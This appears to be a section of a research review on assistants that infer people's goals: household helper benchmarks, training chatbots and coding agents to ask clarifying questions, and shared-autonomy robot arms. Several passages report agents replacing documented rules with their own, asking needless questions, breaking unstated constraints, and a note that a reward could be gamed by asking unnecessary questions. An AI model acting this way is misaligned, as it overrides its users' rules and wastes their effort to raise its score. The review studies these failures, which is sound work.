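*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into two stages. The helper, Bob, first watches a simulated person, Alice, complete a household task once, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. He then joins her in a different apartment, where she has the same goal and they have 250 steps to finish. The main measure is how much faster they finish together than Alice does alone.

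The researchers compared Alice working alone with Alice helped by several versions of Bob. One knew her true goal, one inferred it from the demonstration, one worked towards a random goal, and one acted at random. The version with the true goal helped most, but it also had access to Alice's plan and could avoid duplicating her next step, so knowing the goal does not fully explain its lead. The version that inferred the goal also helped. The version with a random goal often undid Alice's work and conflicted with her in 40% of episodes.

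To help, Bob had to be able to carry out the work as well as infer the goal. A version of Bob that had learned all its behaviour by trial and error helped no more than random actions did. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. A version that chose its next subgoal in the same way but left the individual movements to a planning program did help.

A speedup could also coincide with a lower completion rate. When Alice's goal combined two activities, the inference was less accurate. The best version of Bob still produced a speedup of 21%, but the pair finished within the time limit in only 88.6% of episodes, compared with 95.4% for Alice alone.

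Twelve people then took Alice's place in 90 trials, and the three helpers they tried ranked the same as in simulation. But people coped better with the random-goal helper than the simulated Alice did. *Watch-And-Help* describes one episode in which the helper wrongly assumed that a wine glass belonged in the dishwasher. The simulated Alice kept moving the glass back to the table, and the helper kept taking it away. A real player put everything else on the table first and returned to the glass at the end.

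### Inferring the goal while helping

People at home don't usually demonstrate a task for a helper first. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the demonstration in *NOPA*, so the helper has to infer the goal from the person's actions while they work together. The 661 possible goals vary in which objects the person needs, how many, and where to put them.

A neural network proposes 20 goals that fit what has changed in the apartment so far. For each goal, a planning program predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something outside that prediction, the helper discards the goal. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more.

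The helper then looks for a subgoal that would be useful under many of the remaining proposals. Leaving out a penalty for disturbing the home, it scores each subgoal as

$$V = p\,\max(L_M - L_H,\, 0) - L_H,$$

where $p$ is the share of proposals that include the subgoal, and $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the steps that the person and the helper would each need to reach it. Suppose the person certainly wants a plate, but could be taking it to either of two tables. Alone, they would have it in hand after 12 steps and on a table after 15. The helper could hand it over in 3 steps, which scores $1 \times 9 - 3 = 6$, or put it on one of the tables in 5, which scores $0.5 \times 10 - 5 = 0$. It hands over the plate and leaves the choice of table to the person.

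With a simulated person, this helper produced a larger speedup than three others: one that committed to the most probable goal, one that picked a random goal, and one that looked for steps useful under any goal without inferring the person's goal. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 129%, which means the pair needed 44% of the time the person needed alone. When Puig and colleagues removed the check against the person's actions but kept the same planner, the speedup fell significantly, so part of the helper's advantage came from better inference. In 40 trials with ten people, the helpers they tested ranked in the same order.

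### Learning from behaviour without labels

The researchers trained the goal-proposing network on up to 6,000 simulated episodes, each labelled with its true goal. Recordings of real people rarely have such labels. *MindZero* describes how to train a language model to infer goals from behaviour alone.

At each step, the model reads what the person has done so far, proposes several goals $g_i$ and gives each a probability $q_i$. Training rewards it with

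$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid g_i)\,P(g_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first sum is high if the proposed goals are plausible and make the person's actions likely. The second part is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals.

Suppose the model proposes "set the table" and "load the dishwasher", and the products in the square brackets are 0.06 and 0.02. The reward is highest, at −2.53, when the model gives these goals probabilities of 75% and 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities if these are the only two possible goals. An even split gives a reward of −2.67, and putting all the probability on "set the table" gives −2.81. Without the entropy bonus, putting all the probability on "set the table" would give the highest reward. The model can also raise its reward by replacing a poor proposal with a goal that explains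 the actions better.

Training needs no goal labels, but it does need a human model, which estimates how likely a person's actions are under each goal. The human model is a planning program in a block-moving game and a language model with 235 billion parameters in the household, more than 70 times as many as the smallest model being trained. If the human model predicts human behavior incorrectly, the trained model can learn the same errors. In the household, the human model also rates how plausible each goal is, $P(g_i)$. Without this rating, the trained model could infer that the person wanted every object in the apartment, which would explain almost anything they picked up.

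The block-moving game has eight objects. The person wants to put two of them together, and the helper tries to bring one of the two. The household test uses the online version of *Watch-And-Help*. In both tests, the helper receives no request and infers the goal from the person's actions. The table shows speedups with a simulated person. The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B in the block-moving game and Qwen3-4B in the household test.

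| What infers the goal | Block-moving | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Small model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small model, trained | 23.0% | 19.1% |

In the block-moving game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini kept changing their predictions, and the helper kept changing direction and did not pick anything up before the task ended. This happened even though Gemini 3 Flash was right about the person's intentions 68% of the time in a separate test of questions with two possible answers. The household test is the fairer comparison, because the trained model had an extra hint in the block-moving game. All the household helpers used the same planner, designed by Puig and colleagues, so the differences in their results come from how they inferred goals.

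The household test has only 16 episodes, so a lead of 1.4 percentage points over Gemini is weak evidence that the small model is better. Because the helper had to act in real time, the large models also answered without reasoning first, and newer models have since replaced them. The more useful finding is that training let a model small enough to run locally help about as much as a far larger one.

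### Too late or too early

A helper that waits to be certain has less work left to share. Suppose the person has completed a fraction $f$ of the job when the helper recognises the goal, and the two then split the rest evenly without getting in each other's way. The time falls to $f + (1-f)/2$, which gives a speedup of

$$\frac{2}{1+f} - 1.$$

An assistant that recognises the goal after a tenth of the job gives a speedup of 82%. The speedup falls to 33% if it recognises the goal halfway through, and to 5% if it does so after nine-tenths. In the block-moving game, the untrained models' accuracy stayed very low until near the end, when even a correct guess could save little time.

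*MindZero* measured how much guessing too early reduces the speedup in the household by changing how the small model handles uncertainty. The speedup was 19.1% when the model considered several possible goals and 10.3% when it named only the most likely one. A version trained without the entropy bonus tended to become overconfident too soon, and its speedup was 5.2%. Removing the judgment of which goals are plausible had a smaller effect, reducing the speedup to 17.0%.

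The results also held with 12 students, who each did four household tasks. The untrained small model sped people up by an average of 2.6% and slowed them down on two of the tasks. The trained model gave a 19.7% speedup and Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4%, but the difference was not significant. The published standard errors match those calculated across the four tasks rather than the 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between these two models. There is stronger evidence that the untrained model helped less, because it did worse than the trained model on all four tasks.

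These tests show that better inference helps when the planner is held fixed. But none of them included a helper that knew the true goal, so they don't show how much of the remaining inefficiency comes from wrong guesses and how much from the planner.

### When both partners know the task

The *PARTNR* benchmark (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) gives both partners the task in words, for example "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink," so neither has to infer the goal. They don't know where the objects are, and the robot cannot do some jobs, such as washing up. The partners still have to divide the work and notice what the other has already done.

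In simulated homes, 129 people worked either alone or with a robot controlled by another person or a language model. The two models tested were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and a version with 8 billion, fine-tuned on the larger model's successful runs. The last column of the table converts step counts into speedups.

| Team | Task success | Steps | Robot's share of the work | Speedup over one person |
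|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% | +29% |
| Person and 70B model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% | −29% |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% | −12% |

Even though the language models knew the goal, people finished later with them than they would have alone. The models did take over some of the work, which could matter to someone who finds carrying things difficult. The small model chose its actions 8.6 times as fast as the large one, and Chang and colleagues attribute part of the small model's better result with people to this speed.

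Most of the delay came after the search. People working with the fine-tuned model picked up their first object after 2,165 steps on average, compared with 2,459 for people working alone. People with the model then took about 1,280 more steps to finish, while people alone took about 590.

Simulated teams had the same difficulty. One 70B model working alone needed 2,519 steps, and two separate copies working together needed 3,295. When a single model controlled both bodies, and so knew what each was going to do, it needed 2,298. All three arrangements succeeded about equally often. The separate copies each knew the task but not the other's plan, and they repeated finished work or moved things that the task didn't require.

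Those experiments used models from 2024. Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, repeated the simulated part with OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. o3-mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o, but separate planners still took an average of 4,977 steps, compared with 2,815 when one planner controlled both bodies. The step counts varied widely between episodes, and no real people took part.

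The helper in the earlier household test also knew the goal and produced a 129% speedup, but it could see the whole apartment and used a fast planning program. The contrast suggests that much depends on what happens once the goal is known. The tasks and partners were different, so the two numbers don't directly measure the effect of planning. An experiment could measure it by giving each of several planners the true goal, an inferred goal and a random one.

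### Seeing what the partner is doing

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) tested separately whether a language model coordinates better when it can see its partner and when it can predict the partner's next move. The experiments used 1,000 of the same household tasks and four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both partners were language models that were given the task in words and could not message each other about their plans.

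In some runs, each agent could see what its partner was doing whenever they were in the same room. This reduced wasted effort for every model. In other runs, the agents automatically pooled what they knew about the location and state of objects when they met, which cut the number of steps by up to 25% with little effect on success. The weakest model did worst when it had this pooled knowledge but could not see its partner, possibly because it could not tell why objects had moved.

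When each agent was asked to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, success fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The predictions were often wrong. Even with complete knowledge of the home, the two Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. Some of the correct predictions only described what the partner was already doing. The prompts that asked for predictions were also longer, because they listed the partner's possible actions, and the extra length may explain some of the drop in success.

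The agents already knew the goal and were predicting single actions, so the result is not evidence against inferring goals. A helper may know that someone is laying the table but not whether they will fetch the forks or the plates next. In these homes, an agent did better by watching what its partner picked up than by trying to predict it.

Language-model agents can also fail because they take too long to decide. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this often happened to teams of models given stated goals, such as building a shelter before lava arrived. Teams with one coordinator did better than teams whose members planned separately, but worse than a scheduling program with handwritten rules and full knowledge of the game.

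A helper's success can also depend on its partner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) paired different kinds of agents on a task with a 15-step limit. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in all ten episodes, two language-model planners in six, and a mixed pair in none. Ten episodes is a very small sample, and a pair with a 25% success rate would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. But the result suggests that testing a language-model helper only with another language model could be misleading.

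In Overcooked, the soup-making game from the earlier experiments with human models, both players know the goal but not each other's plan, so the person may need to predict the agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program on an agent's past games to predict its next few moves, and showed these to the human player as arrows on the kitchen floor. The agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models, played exactly as before, but the teams performed better and people reported a clearer idea of what their partner was about to do.

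## Language-model assistants trained on whole conversations

A household helper that sees someone fetch plates has to guess what the plates are for, whereas a chatbot can ask users about their goals. Standard preference training does little to encourage asking, because raters or a judge model score one reply at a time.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model assumes that the user also wants everything in lower case and common words such as "the" removed. The user corrects it, but the final code is still wrong. Another model first asks what the user prefers, and its code then passes every test. A judge that rates the helpfulness of only each model's first reply prefers the ordinary model's.

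### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by simulating the conversation it leads to. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more exchanges. They do this three times for each candidate reply and average the reward

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + I.$$

$S$ measures how well the result meets the user's goal, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $I$ is a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1. For code, the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.0005 per token, so 1,000 tokens subtract half a point.

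Suppose guessing produces working code 40% of the time, takes 1,500 tokens and gets an interactivity rating of 0.3. Asking a question first produces working code 70% of the time, takes 1,200 tokens and gets a rating of 0.8. Guessing scores $0.4 - 0.75 + 0.3 = -0.05$, and asking scores $0.7 - 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.9$. If training scored only the code in the first reply, guessing would score 0.4 and asking would score 0.

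This training has the main parts of an assistance game. The model playing the user gets a prompt containing the hidden goal, such as a finished article that would satisfy the user, and instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The assistant sees only the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for chatbots.

But the assistant only has to learn which replies score well. It doesn't have to keep a belief about the goal, as AssistanceZero does when it predicts the blueprint. Its reward comes partly from comparing the result with a reference and partly from a judge model, which rates interactivity and also marks the answers in mathematics. In an assistance game, a question is worth only what its answer adds to the shared reward. Here, the interactivity rating accounts for 0.5 of the 0.95-point difference in reward between asking and guessing,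 and the judge's instructions give top marks for asking all relevant questions. An assistant could therefore raise its score by asking a short question whose answer it doesn't need.

### Documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask clarifying questions. The tests used 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 hard mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches the target article.

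| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code pass rate | Mathematics correct | Assistant's tokens per conversation (documents / code / mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 2,490 / 1,590 / 3,400 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2,180 / 1,510 / 2,900 |
| Trained on simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2,000 / 1,310 / 2,370 |

The trained assistant scored 18.5% higher on the tasks than the prompted one on average, but the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, it gave eight more correct answers out of 200, which could be chance. The results are more convincing together, because all four versions that Wu and colleagues trained beat the prompted model on all three tasks. Interactivity rose by 46% on average, but this is a weaker result because the training directly rewarded interactivity.

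These results don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the comparison models had no extra training. Wu and colleagues tested that effect separately on the document task. They trained one version on the same mixture of task success, efficiency and interactivity, but scored each reply immediately instead of simulating what came next. It did worse on document quality, length and interactivity than the versions trained with simulated future turns. This is the most direct evidence that multi-turn training works better than single-turn training, though it covers only one task and a simulated user.

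### Two studies with people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and 57% of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39% of the original model's users. Users of the trained assistant also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one, which implies that prompting the model to ask questions made sessions about 6% longer. Users complained that the prompted model kept asking the same things, and one user of the trained assistant also had to repeat information.

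Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not show whether better questions let people finish in fewer. It also left out the version trained on immediate rewards, so some of the benefit may come from extra training of any kind.

A later experiment casts doubt on how reliably such training helps people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes training a 3-billion-parameter assistant on whole conversations, each scored at the end by judge models given the user's hidden intent. Training with a language model prompted to act as the user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people doing the same kinds of writing task preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user was instead a model fine-tuned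 on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

In the study, 283 participants saw two assistants' replies side by side and chose one at every turn. Such choices may undervalue a question that helps later in the conversation, and the rewards differed from those Wu and colleagues used, so the result doesn't refute theirs. But it shows that a 20-point gain in simulated conversations can bring real users no measurable benefit.

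### Full, vague and clarified instructions

Software tasks allow a cleaner test of asking clarifying questions, because a program can check the result. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems until important details were missing. They gave coding agents the full report, the short report alone, or the short report with a requirement to question a simulated user who had the full one.

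Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems when it asked questions as it did with full reports, and for Llama 3.1 70B the figure was 54%. But Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked, 75 on average compared with 65 when it guessed. Most of these models are now several generations old.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and larger jobs. It adapted 100 commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each paying the freelancer at least $4,000. The table shows how often the finished software passed every test.

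| Model | Vague request, no questions | Vague request, questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The scores when agents ask no questions understate how well guessing would often work in practice. An agent that fails one test fails the whole job, and the tests require particular input and output formats that it may have no way to guess. GPT-5.6 Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking anything.

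The gap between the last two columns comes largely from questions the agents never asked. Across nine models, the simulated client had fully revealed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agents stopped asking. The client volunteered little beyond what the agent asked, and another model checked its replies for mistakes. A real client might mention more, but could also be wrong or slow to respond.

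### Obeying the instruction or looking behind it

Asking the user questions cannot help if the user doesn't know the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so if the agent simply obeys, the module will charge customers twice.

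Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The instruction covered at most two of the five. They tested the same models with two prompts, telling them in one to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing beyond it, and in the other to treat it as evidence, inspect the project and ask if necessary. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a command follower with a goal-inferring assistant. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

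| Model | Literal, first try | Evidence, first try | Literal, within four tries | Evidence, within four tries | Full instruction, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 14% | 30% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 3% | 22% | 23% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 38% | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 25% | 39% | 61% | 81% |

After each failed try, the simulated user reported a consequence, such as a double charge, without stating the rule behind it. Trying to infer the goal behind the instruction helped all eight of the leading models tested, raising the share of requirements met on the first try by 16 to 34 percentage points. The models still did far worse than when they had full instructions. In a sample of 100 failed runs, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own in 25, and in another 21 it ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed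 it. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tried.

Following instructions literally is never enough in these tasks, so they exaggerate the harm it does in ordinary work. But incomplete instructions seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the job turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred about half of them from the project itself.

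### Asking too often, too late or not at all

Training an assistant to ask more does not necessarily teach it when to ask. Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained on coding and gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The trained model was 1.9 times as likely to ask when a question was ambiguous as when it was clear, only slightly better than the original model's 1.7. For GPT-4o, which seldom asked, the ratio was 3.5.

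Prompts can have the same effect. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and encouraged Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check for missing details, it failed to ask about 9% of the vague reports, down from 81%. But it also asked about 24% of the complete reports, up from none. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with stronger encouragement, missing 18% of the vague reports and asking needlessly about 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the prompts. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects possible questions and then selects those whose answers would change the program. With a limit of five questions, it chose better ones than three competing methods did on all four models tested.

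An assistant can also ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a long task. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was a tenth of the way through, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Asking anything after that point gave worse results than never asking.

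Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they let agents keep questioning the client while writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Changing a half-written program to fit a new answer is harder than moving blocks in Minecraft. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end, perhaps because they confused their earlier assumptions with what the client had since told them.

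Missing information is most troubling when the agent can still finish the task without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints in 48 computer tasks, and recorded 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent that has no way of knowing a rule can still ask before it opens files that might be off limits.

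Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the fully specified task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the violations.

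## Robot control: following the joystick or inferring the goal

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick gives it instructions continuously. In direct teleoperation, the arm just follows the joystick's movements, which is the simplest form of command following. In shared autonomy, the robot also infers which object the person is steering towards and helps the arm reach it. Experiments in this field measure real people's physical effort, and many include a command-following baseline, which most of the studies covered so far lack. Their main weakness is that the robot usually has only a few possible goals to choose from.

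### Helping before the target is certain

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the problem as a POMDP whose hidden state is the object the person wants. The robot keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each possible target $g$. When the person moves the joystick, the robot raises the probability of the targets that the movement approaches efficiently. As in CLIPS, the robot does not count its own movements as evidence.

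The robot then looks for the movement $a$ with the lowest expected cost over all the targets:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u).$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $u$ is the joystick input, and $Q_g$ is the cost of making the movement and then finishing the task if $g$ is the target, including a penalty for departing from the joystick input. Finding the best movement would take too much computation, so the robot plans as if it will learn the target at the next step. It therefore never asks a question or makes a movement just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits joystick control, because the person keeps providing information anyway and would probably find questions frustrating.

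Suppose a cup and a can stand 30 cm ahead of the gripper, the cup 10 cm to the left and the can 10 cm to the right. The robot can move 10 cm, and the less distance remains, the better.

| Movement | Left to cup | Left to can | Average if cup is 50% likely | Average if cup is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm |
| Straight ahead | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm |
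| Towards the cup | 21.6 cm | 24.4 cm | 23.0 cm | 21.9 cm |

Even if the robot doesn't know which object the person wants, it can save about 9 cm by going straight ahead. Once the gripper is level with the objects and midway between them, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot has no reason to go either way. If the person then nudges the joystick left and the cup becomes 80% likely to be the target, moving 5 cm left reduces the average remaining distance from 10 cm to $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 7$ cm.

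Most earlier systems predicted a single target and helped only once they were confident of it. In the example, such a robot would leave the whole approach to the person. Javdani and colleagues point out that predicting a single target in a cluttered scene is difficult and sometimes impossible, so the person may get little help.

### Faster, but not preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared the two approaches with ten people experienced in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. Both systems used the same program to predict the target, so they differed only in how they acted on the prediction. The older system gave no help at the start and more as the hand got closer to an object.

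People finished significantly faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The researchers discarded failed grasps, two with each system, and had people repeat them, so the reported times don't include the time lost to them.

The participants noticed that they were faster with the new system, yet they leaned towards the older one. On a scale from 1 (prefer the older system) to 7 (prefer the new one), their average rating was 2.9. Asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated the older one 4.9 out of 7 and the new one 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to establish which system users prefer, but Javdani and colleagues had expected the opposite result.

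The participants' reason was that they felt more in control with the older system. One had learned to work faster with the new system but still disliked feeling that "it has a mind of it's own", and another said it made movements they did not expect. In the recordings, some of those who liked the new system let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the older system often pushed against the new system's help, apparently because the robot was taking a different route from the one they had in mind.

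The robot's model of the person doesn't account for either habit, because it is based on the assumption that people steer as they would without help. One participant began to like the new system after learning how it behaved, so longer practice might have changed the ratings.

### When guessing is worse than obeying

Both systems in that study inferred the target, and participants used the joystick without assistance only in training. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared goal inference with direct teleoperation, with 13 able-bodied people controlling a two-armed robot on wheels. In one task, they had the robot take a jar of pasta from a shelf, drive to a table and pour the pasta into a container of their choice.

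| Control method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Target inferred from distance | 40.3% | 248 s |
| Target inferred from distance over time, with Bayes' rule | 45.0% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 219 s |

Two of the three goal-inferring methods did much worse than a robot that only followed commands. They relied on how near the gripper was to each object, which in one test led to the prediction that the person wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener. One participant worried that the robot might "accelerate towards me and hit me". CASPER, the third method, uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o, which can take into account that pasta usually goes in a pan. All three methods used the same programs for carrying out actions, and the two older ones also used CASPER's prediction of which action the person wanted, so most of the difference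 in their performance comes from how they choose the object.

CASPER's lead over direct teleoperation is harder to interpret, because the robot also pours, grasps and opens doors by itself once it has inferred the goal. Users might have done just as well by choosing "pour into the pan" from a menu.

Unlike the method of Javdani and colleagues, CASPER waits for a confident prediction before helping. It runs the model several times on the same recent movements, makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree, and acts only after the person presses a key to confirm. Waiting makes sense when the robot carries out whole actions, because pouring pasta into the wrong container doesn't help with any other goal. It also delays the help, and several participants found the system slow to respond.

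### Speaking the goal and steering the details

Vision-language-action models are trained on large collections of robot data and turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these models, π0.5, without further training. The user says what to do, for example "put the grape in the drawer", and the model moves the arm towards the grape. The system hands control to the user just before the gripper closes or opens, when such models often fail. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

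Assistron thus gets the overall goal from speech and keeps no list of possible targets. The Bayesian part concerns the next few movements. When the user moves the joystick, the system treats the input $u$ as evidence about the intended movement $a$:

$$P(a \mid u) \propto P(u \mid a)\,P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is how likely the model was to make that movement anyway. In a simplified case with bell-shaped probabilities, suppose the model favours moving 4 cm left with a variance of 4, and the joystick indicates 2 cm right with a variance of 1. The most probable intended movement is then

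$$\frac{-4/4 + 2/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 0.8 \text{ cm to the right}.$$

The joystick counts for more because its variance is smaller, but the model still affects the result.

Song and colleagues recruited 17 able-bodied novices, who had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a photograph. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups.

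| | Direct joystick | Assistron | Model with voice commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 96.3% | 91.3% | 13.7% |
| Completion time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s | Ran out of time |

Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick alone and left more subtasks unfinished, but it took less effort to use. People used the joystick for 41.7% of the session and spoke for 14.8%, and the arm worked alone for the rest. Song and colleagues describe this as halving the active control time, which slightly overstates the reduction. If people with the direct joystick steered throughout, they were active for 306 seconds. Assistron's users spent less than half as long on the joystick, 135 seconds, but they also spoke for 48 seconds, so their total active time was 183 seconds, or 40% less.

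The percentages of completed subtasks match 77, 73 and 11 out of 80. A total of 80 would be five subtasks for each of 16 people, so the results may leave out one of the 17 participants. On those numbers, people failed seven subtasks with Assistron and three with the joystick. Some of the trouble came from the model misinterpreting the task. In one session, it lost sight of the red cup and tried to drop the pen in the wrong place. It also stayed at the drawer after opening it instead of going to fetch the grape, and the user had to pull the arm away.

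Participants reported significantly less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick alone, and rated it as quicker and easier to use, although it took 19 seconds longer on average. They also trusted it less and agreed less that it did what they wanted. People who were slow with the joystick alone saved the most time with Assistron. Part of this pattern could be chance, because people who have a bad first run usually do better on the second.

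A robot can provide some of the same benefit without inferring anything about the person. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the same kind of model with a joystick in three ways and did not tell participants which one they were using. In the simplest, the model controls the robot until the person touches the joystick, and then the robot follows the joystick exactly. Using this version with a real robot arm, 13 people succeeded in 77.4% of attempts and steered 44% of the time. The success rate was 34.5% with direct teleoperation and 8.3% with the model alone. Six of the 13 ranked this version first, and none ranked direct teleoperation first.

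An even blend of the two sets of commands worked less well when the model was wrong. In simulation, where one task required people to push steadily against the model, the blend succeeded no more often than direct teleoperation. People don't have to push against the model when the robot fully obeys them on request, which may explain why they liked having this much automation.

### Why people want to keep control

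People can dislike a robot's help even when it has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave the robot the location of the object to grasp, then varied how much the robot, rather than the joystick, determined the direction of each movement. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but the 24 participants felt less that they were causing the movement. Longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of control (a correlation of 0.52).

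When participants could set how much control the robot had with a dial, they chose about half in 54% of trials, nearly full automation in 20% and no automation in 5%. The dial started at half, and participants didn't touch it during the task in two-thirds of trials, so the 54% may be weak evidence that they preferred that setting.

Those participants came from a general pool, and people who depend on a robot arm may feel differently. Collier and colleagues describe an older study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an arm for three weeks. Full automation took significantly less effort, but participants were more satisfied on average with manual control. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes interviews and home visits in which potential users of an assistive arm said they always wanted to be in control and were wary of failures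 by fully autonomous robots.

Participants in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) placed more weight on control for risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. They also felt strongly in control of a robot that acted by itself if they had programmed it, which suggests that people can feel in control without steering every movement. In *Control Without Control* (2026), some people fed by a robot that adapted to their behaviour felt in control because it moved only when they were ready, though a few preferred to signal by opening their mouths.

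Showing people what the robot has inferred may help too. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people tried several interfaces for shelving and sorting objects. For each task, 88% preferred versions with visual or spoken feedback. Only 4% preferred direct teleoperation for shelving and 8% for sorting, while 8% and 4% preferred shared autonomy without feedback. The participant who complained that the robot had a mind of its own might have objected less if it had shown where it was going.

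### Beyond a few objects on a table

Most of these robots choose among objects that researchers have listed in advance. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) used six objects in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. Their system infers the target from the person's joystick input and gaze, and helps more as its uncertainty falls. If a cup and a can were equally likely targets, it would leave the person in full control, even though moving straight ahead would help in either case. In a test with 20 people, the system cut retrieval time by at least 61% and joystick input by at least 60% compared with two other shared-autonomy methods that based their help on distance. The test did not include direct teleoperation, so it does not show how much time or effort the system would save someone who can steer the robot without help.

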